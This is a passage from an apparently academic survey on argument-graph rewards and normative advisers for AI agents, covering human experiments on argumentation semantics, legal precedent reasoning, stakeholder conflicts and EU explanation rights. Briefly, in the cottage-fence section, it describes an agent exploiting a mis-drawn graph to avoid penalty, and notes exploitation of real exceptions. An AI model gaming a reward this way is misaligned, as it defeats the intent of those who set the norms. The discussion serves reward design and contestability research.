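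In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) first checked whether people saw the intended attacks. They asked 130 students to draw the attacks among three to five arguments, discuss their drawings in a group and then draw them again individually. The students found 64% of the attacks the theory predicted before the discussion and 80% afterwards. People can therefore learn to identify these attacks fairly well, but an auditor working alone might miss about a third of them.

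The students then judged each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. In cases of floating reinstatement, most accepted the defended argument, rejected its attacker and left the two conflicting defenders undecided. In another case, three defenders attacked one another in a cycle. Grounded and preferred semantics leave every argument in that graph undecided, but the students most often rejected the defended argument before the discussion and most often accepted it afterwards.

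That final verdict matches *CF2 semantics*, a less familiar way to compute extensions. CF2 starts with the cycle and chooses a largest possible set of arguments that do not conflict, here any one of the three defenders. It then deletes whatever the chosen argument attacks and continues along the arrows. Every choice removes the attacker of the defended argument, so that argument is accepted. Only 25 students saw this case. The instructions also told all participants to accept an argument by default and ignore their own knowledge, so they had already learned some of the rules before judging the arguments.

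No single semantics seems to fit everyone. According to Bodanza and Freidin, Cramer and Guillaume found that in more complex graphs some people used a simple strategy that matched the grounded extension, while others used a more demanding strategy that CF2 predicted well. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found that people agreed with the formal verdict in most cases. Bodanza and Freidin attribute the exceptions to what people already knew about the subject.

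Some people accept arguments that attack each other, which every semantics in Dung's theory forbids. Bodanza and Freidin report that Rosenfeld and Kraus found a significant share of people doing this in a survey and explained it partly by a wish to appear impartial. In later work with more than 1,000 people, Rosenfeld and Kraus used machine learning to predict which arguments people would choose. The predictions were good, especially when they included how closely the arguments were related. A formal theory with both attacks and supports predicted the choices poorly.

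Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question the graphs used in this research. In one example, someone says a couple should buy an SUV, and the reply is that they can't afford one. Rosenfeld and Kraus treated this as a one-way attack, but it could equally be a conflict between two conclusions. When people's judgments don't match a graph, the researcher may have drawn it incorrectly.

### What a mismatch means for the reward

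Whether these results count against argument-based reward depends on what the graph is for. If the semantics is a standard of correct reasoning, people's deviations from it do not refute it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare it with probability theory, which remains the standard even though people generally reason poorly about probabilities. Bodanza and Freidin say that a VAF can still describe an idealised audience that ignores biases and unspoken arguments.

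This defence requires an independent reason to accept the standard. The claim that people reason badly cannot alone settle the choice between grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics, because each is a different standard of good reasoning. Rahwan and colleagues note that researchers usually defend a semantics with examples where its results seem right, and that others can often find examples with the same structure where its results seem wrong. They therefore want experiments to complement researchers' intuitions.

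If the graph is meant to represent an audience's judgment, a mismatch means that the reward misrepresents it. Suppose a city trains an agent on a graph meant to represent residents' views. If nearly all the residents reject an argument that the judge accepts, as the students did with $D$, the reward is not faithful to their views, however well the developer knows logic. The developer should look for a missing argument, a wrong label or an unsuitable semantics.

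The taxi's norms are closer to the first kind of use. The police want "parking nearby" to defeat the exception for taxis, so a passer-by who finds the exception more convincing may misread the reward but has not shown that it is wrong. Low agreement with reinstatement makes a reward harder to inspect in either kind of use, but it shows that the reward is inaccurate only when the graph is meant to represent people's judgments.

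A developer can test for this before training by asking people to judge a sample of cases and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The developer then needs to ask a follow-up question about each disagreement, because a person who changes their mind after learning how defence works may have misunderstood the graph, whereas one who raises a new objection has found a gap in it.

### Testing whether people can contest a reward

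These experiments measured how people judge arguments. They did not test whether people can find an error in an AI system's decision and get it corrected. Research on tools for analysing arguments also covers a different task. In *text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021), for example, 20 people analysed political debates with text and graph editors, and each format had advantages.

In 2027, a project by Chaput and colleagues is due to design a test of whether non-specialists can understand AJAR's ethical judgments. They also intend to explain the rewards through a dialogue. Their simulated agents are gardeners who plant and sell flowers, which can earn them money, reduce pollution and support biodiversity, though these goals sometimes conflict. People need to understand a judgment to contest it on good grounds, but they may understand why a gardener received a reward of 1/2 and still not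 know what objection would change it.

Researchers could adapt the proposed taxi experiment, in which auditors look for planted mistakes, to this garden and extend it to measure contestability. Suppose a gardener sells a mature rose, and the judge for pollution has a con, "removing the rose lets pollution build up", and a neutral argument that attacks it, "this plot is already clean". The plot is 60% polluted, but the researchers have deliberately recorded it as clean. The neutral argument then defeats the con, and AJAR returns 1/2 instead of 0. A participant who can contest this reward would object that the plot is polluted and predict that the reward will fall to 0.

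The experiment could have five steps:

1. Participants judge the gardener's action themselves before they see any reward.
2. They see the reward with an argument graph, with a rubric, or with written reasons from a learned reward model. Chance decides which.
3. Half the cases contain a planted error, such as a false fact, a missing argument, a wrong attack or a ranking that the audience did not choose.
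4. Participants accept the reward or object to it. Those who object state their ground and predict the corrected reward.
5. The researchers make the correction, compare the new reward with the prediction, and retrain the agent to see whether its behaviour changes.

The experiment needs cases without errors to show whether people can tell faulty rewards from correct ones. If people object to 80% of the faulty rewards but also to 60% of the correct ones, they are objecting to most rewards, faulty or not. The researchers should therefore compare the difference between these two rates across the three formats, and record separately whether people gave the right ground for objecting. Asking only whether people trust the explanation would not show whether they can detect errors, because a persuasive explanation may lead them to accept one.

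Predictions in step 4 would show where the graph itself causes difficulty. Correcting the false fact removes the argument "this plot is already clean". But if a participant must add a new argument that attacks it, predicting the result requires an understanding of reinstatement, which few people showed in the weather example. Giving half of each group a short tutorial would show whether instruction removes the difficulty.

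Such an experiment would need more people than most of the experiments described here. If 60% of people found an error with one format and 75% with another, researchers would need about 150 people per format, each judging one case, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also recruit people affected by such decisions, since students judging an invented garden have little reason to pursue an objection.

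## Norms and legal cases

Researchers have used value-based argumentation longest in law, where judges have the authority to rank the values. People who think a ranking is wrong can challenge it through established court procedures. Legal cases are therefore a useful test of whether a ranking drawn from past decisions can guide new ones.

### How precedents reveal a ranking

A past decision can show how a court weighed competing values. Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, illustrate this with three disputes about wild animals:

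- *Keeble v Hickeringill*: Keeble made his living by luring ducks to his own pond and shooting them. Hickeringill maliciously scared them away with guns. Keeble won.
- *Pierson v Post*: Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Pierson won.
- *Young v Hitchens*: Young had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens went through the gap and caught them. Both were commercial fishermen.

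Bench-Capon and Sartor treat *Young* as undecided and ask what the other two cases imply. They describe each case by its *factors*, which are reasons to decide for one side. Each factor promotes a value. None of the three plaintiffs possessed the animals. This factor favours the defendant and promotes the value of less litigation, since a clear rule about possession discourages lawsuits. If a plaintiff was earning a living, that factor favours the plaintiff and promotes productivity.

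These two factors conflict in *Keeble*, which the plaintiff won. This suggests that productivity outranks less litigation, and so Young should get the fish. But a lawyer for Hitchens can reach the opposite result by adding a factor.

| Added factor | What *Keeble* then shows | Further preference needed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Productivity outranks less litigation | None | Young |
| Keeble was on his own land | Productivity and property together outrank less litigation | Less litigation outranks productivity | Hitchens |
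| Hitchens was also earning a living | Productivity outranks less litigation | Productivity and less litigation together outrank productivity alone | Hitchens |

No precedent supports the further preference in the second row, so Bench-Capon and Sartor call it arbitrary. The preference in the third row is easier to defend, because it requires only that promoting two values is better than promoting one of them. Hitchens won the real case, apparently for this reason.

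All three readings fit the earlier decisions, so precedents don't fully determine the ranking. Similarly, Alcaraz's two graphs both fitted the same Moral Machine data. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring a theory that explains more cases, contains no contradictory preferences and uses fewer factors.

### The fox under two rankings

Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, represent the wild animal cases as a value-based argumentation framework with 24 arguments. Five of them are enough to follow the main dispute in *Pierson*:

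- $R$: Post had a right to the fox.
- $N$ (clear law): Post did not possess the fox.
- $E$ (clear law): Post had made an effort to secure the fox that promised success.
- $M$ (clear law): Mere pursuit is not enough.
- $O$ (useful activity): A reasonable prospect of capture is enough.

$N$ attacks $R$, $E$ attacks $N$, and $M$ attacks $E$. $M$ and $O$ attack each other, so without a ranking the grounded extension is empty. $R$ is the claim in dispute and has no value of its own, so no ranking blocks $N$'s attack on it.

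| Ranking | Attack that fails | Accepted arguments | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear law above useful activity | $O$ on $M$ | $M, N$ | Pierson |
| Useful activity above clear law | $M$ on $O$ | $O, E, R$ | Post |

Each ranking matches the opinion of one of the judges. Judge Tompkins, writing for the majority, wanted a clear rule about possession, while Judge Livingston dissented because he considered fox hunting useful.

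In *Young*, changing the ranking of the values is not enough to change the outcome. Four arguments form a ring in which each attacks the next and the last attacks the first: "Young lacked possession", "the competition was unfair", "Hitchens was competing" and "Young's effort promised success". The arguments about possession and effort promote clear law, and the two about competition promote economic activity. Whichever value ranks higher, the arguments about effort and unfairness stand, so Young should win.

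The court reached the opposite result by adding an argument that regulating competition is not a matter for courts. Hitchens then wins if this principle outranks economic activity and economic activity outranks clear law. A developer who adjusted only the ranking of the two original values could not have reproduced the court's decision.

### Testing the theories on decided cases

In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) tested this approach on 32 US trade secret cases. They took 26 factors from an earlier legal program and assigned each to one of five values, such as making confidentiality agreements or making reasonable efforts to protect a secret. They built and refined their theories on 14 of the cases and tested them on the other 18.

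When the highest-ranked applicable factor decided each case, the theories got between 3 and 8 of the 18 test cases wrong. This was little or no better than always predicting a win for the plaintiff, which would have got 4 wrong.

Theories that gave each value a weight and compared the two sides' totals did much better. The best got only one of the 32 cases wrong, whereas always choosing the plaintiff would have got 11 wrong. But the 32 include the cases used to build the theories, and Chorley and Bench-Capon tried many combinations of theories and weights, so the best score probably overstates how well the method would do on new cases.

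The case that Chorley and Bench-Capon call *Scientology* shows how the weights work. In one theory, confidentiality agreements have a weight of 1.5, legitimate means of developing a product 0.7 and reasonable efforts 0.3. The plaintiff had an agreement (1.5) and had taken security measures (0.3), for a total of 1.8. The defendant's factors concerned legitimate means (0.7) and the plaintiff's disclosures to outsiders (0.3), for a total of 1.0. The theory therefore predicted a win for the plaintiff, but the defendant won. The prediction became correct when Chorley and Bench-Capon gave ten times the normal weight to factors that usually decide a case alone, such as competitors already knowing the secret.

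Most of the weighted theories also failed on the case *Mineral Deposits*. Chorley and Bench-Capon think the court relied on something that none of their factors represented. They warn that their sample is small and that a theory can predict case outcomes well but explain them badly. The second warning also applies to rewards, because someone contesting a reward needs a correct explanation of it as well as the correct value.

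Later work changed how programs build and structure such theories. Bench-Capon and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90% for AGATHA, a program in which two sides take turns to improve a theory in their own favour. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) uses abstract dialectical frameworks, in which each statement has its own condition for acceptance. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) divides the reasoning that comes after the facts are established into three stages: deciding which factors apply, resolving each issue and determining the outcome. This division could help a challenger say exactly where a decision went wrong.

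### Exceptions and violations

Many norms for artificial agents have exceptions, and some also specify what to do after a violation. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, researchers in artificial intelligence and law, explained the difference in the 1990s with rules for holiday cottages. In their example, a cottage must not have a fence. If it has one in violation of this rule, the fence must be white. As an exception, a cottage by the sea may have a fence.

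A white fence around an inland cottage still violates the first rule, although it complies with the second. A fence around a cottage by the sea violates nothing, because the exception removes the prohibition. If a judge returned −1 for each violated norm, as π-NoCCHIO's does, the signals would be:

| Cottage | Fence | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | None | 0 |
| Inland | White | −1 |
| Inland | Red | −2 |
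| By the sea | White | 0 |

In an argument graph, "the cottage is by the sea" should therefore attack the prohibition, but "there is a white fence" should not. If a designer confused the two, an agent could build a fence inland, paint it white and receive 0. This mistake in the graph differs from norm avoidance, in which the agent exploits a real exception.

### Settling conflicts among stakeholders

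A single agent may be subject to norms from several sources. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018), Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre propose an adviser for such cases and illustrate it with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or also call the police. The arguments are:

- Family: The parents should deal with bad behaviour, so the home should not call the police.
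- Manufacturer: The home should protect its customers' privacy, so it should not call the police.
- Legal system: The behaviour is illegal, so the home should call the police.
- Teenager: Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
- Background knowledge: The smoking is recreational.

The last argument defeats the teenager's. This leaves two preferred extensions, one that supports calling the police and one that opposes it. Liao and colleagues first choose between them with a ranking of values that puts legality at the top and health at the bottom. Each extension promotes several values, so they also need a rule for comparing sets, and the outcome depends on that rule. If they compare the highest value in each set, the extension that supports calling the police wins, and the home calls them. If they compare the lowest, the extensions tie because health appears in both.

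The later version of the architecture, called Jiminy, uses three steps. It first checks whether the relations among the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If the smoking were medical, for example, the teenager's argument would defeat the legal one, and nobody's norms would support calling the police. If a conflict remains, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms and looks for further arguments. The manufacturer's norm against reporting customers has an exception for reports that the law requires, so combining it with the legal norm could remove the manufacturer's objection. The family's objection would remain, so Jiminy would move to the third step and apply rules that determine which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

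The third step resembles a court's choice between values, but it ranks stakeholders rather than values. A parent who contests the decision to call the police would need to argue that the family should have priority over the legal system in this situation, or that one of the earlier steps was wrong.

### When several actions are permissible

An adviser may also have to say that more than one action is acceptable. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker that gives every moral reason two weights. *Justifying weight* helps make an action permissible, and *requiring weight* helps make its alternatives impermissible. An action is permissible compared with another if its justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight.

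In one example, a child is trapped in a burning building. A passer-by can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. The promise has a requiring weight of 25, and watching has no justifying weight against going to the café, so watching is impermissible. Saving the child has a requiring weight of 100, but going to the café has a justifying weight of 525 against it, largely because going there avoids the burns, so the passer-by may go to the café. Saving the child is also permissible.

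The argument graph for this example has three options and one attack, from going to the café on watching. The accepted set contains the two options that are not attacked. If both earned the same reward, the task reward or chance would decide between them, as with the traveller's choice between train and plane. Yu and colleagues also propose ways to choose among permissible options.

The weights can change with the alternatives. The child's death is a reason against going to the café when the alternative is to save the child, but not when the alternative is to watch. A designer who gave each argument one fixed strength could not represent this. Yu and colleagues suggest that the same method could model child custody decisions, in which judges weigh the parents' claims without a predefined rule. They do not claim that Tucker's moral theory applies to law.

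### Advice before an action and reward after it

Jiminy gives advice before the agent acts. In 2021, Neufeld and others introduced a normative supervisor that does the same for a trained agent. It removes actions that would break a norm, and if every action would break a norm, it recommends the least bad action. A reward, by contrast, comes after the action and affects what the agent does later. Neufeld also developed an agent that learns from violations during training, an approach that Alcaraz classifies as a hybrid of explicit rules and learning.

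In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) describe a robot that must fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It can cut through a neighbour's garden, cross the road away from the crossing, or use the crossing and step into water. The robot ranks safety first, its own good condition second and the neighbour's privacy third. The safety argument for the crossing therefore defeats the objection about getting wet, so the robot uses the crossing.

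This conclusion relies on Luo and colleagues' explicit assumption that an action in a given state always has the same result. On a real street, a route may be safe 99 times out of 100. An adviser that considers only the usual result would approve it every time, and about 10 in 1,000 journeys would be unsafe. An adviser that rejected every route with any risk might have none left to recommend.

A learning agent can estimate such risks from experience and choose actions that break norms less often. But this works only for situations that training covered well enough, and Alcaraz points out that learning from penalties does not guarantee what the agent has learned.

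| | Advice before an action | Reward after an action |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | The agent takes no action that the adviser recognises as forbidden, provided it has a permitted alternative and must follow the advice | None for any single action |
| **Uncertain results** | The adviser needs a model of what may happen | The agent can learn how often violations occur |
| **Available after training** | The graph, and a record of the arguments behind each piece of advice | The policy, plus the graph and training log if the developer keeps them |
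| **Effect of correcting the graph** | Changes the next piece of advice | Changes nothing until the developer retrains the agent |
| **Cost when the agent is in use** | One evaluation for each decision | None |

A developer can combine a reward based on an argumentation graph with an adviser that uses the same graph. The agent would learn from the reward to avoid likely violations, and the adviser would check each action before the agent takes it. The records would show why the adviser allowed or blocked an action, but not why the policy proposed it.

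### From one dispute to millions of rewards

A court chooses between values to settle one dispute. Each side can argue its case, the judge gives reasons, and the loser may be able to appeal. Later courts can also limit the decision, as happened when the court did not award Young the fish despite *Keeble*. A reward rule applies the same ranking of values to every training situation, and nobody is there to argue that a particular situation is different.

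In the fox case, that ranking can determine whether an agent learns to take an animal someone else is chasing. If $N$ is a pro for taking it, $R$ is a con and the other arguments are neutral, AJAR's ratio gives a reward of 1 under Tompkins's ranking and 0 under Livingston's. The agent would therefore learn to take the fox if trained on Tompkins's ranking and to leave it if trained on Livingston's.

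If a higher court later adopted Livingston's ranking, lower courts could apply it to their next case. The developer could quickly recompute every logged reward, but the agent would keep taking foxes until it was retrained. At 1,000 decisions a day, a week's delay would mean 7,000 decisions based on the overruled ranking. An adviser with the corrected graph could block such actions in the meantime.

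Bench-Capon and Sartor note that rankings of values differ between jurisdictions and change over time, and that one role of judges is to articulate their community's priorities. A developer who takes a ranking from case law should therefore record where and when it applied, and check it again when courts decide new cases. Unlike a judge, the developer has no authority to settle questions the courts have left open.

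### What EU law requires

Alcaraz cites the EU's AI Act as one reason opaque learning systems are no longer acceptable. The Act and the GDPR give people rights to an explanation of decisions that affect them, but not of the rewards used in training.

The GDPR's main rules on automated decisions cover those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives them the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

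In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

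Article 86 of the AI Act gives a separate right to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article does not itself create a right to contest the decision.

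A readable reward would not satisfy these requirements on its own. Suppose a lender trains an agent with a graph in which a career break for parental leave does not count against an applicant. The trained policy might still reject such applicants because it relies on something correlated with parental leave. If they were given the graph, they would learn what the lender meant to reward, but not the principles the agent applied.

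To explain how different data would have changed the result, the lender would have to run the policy again with that data. It could do this even if the reward came from an opaque neural network. The graph would be more useful if the lender also evaluated it for each application and let the outcome determine the decision, because the accepted arguments would then be the actual reasons for the decision.

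The right to contest a decision also requires a person who can review and change it. A reviewer could use the graph to find the disputed argument and then approve the loan. Article 22 does not expressly require the lender to retrain the agent, so the next applicant with the same history might have to contest the same mistake.
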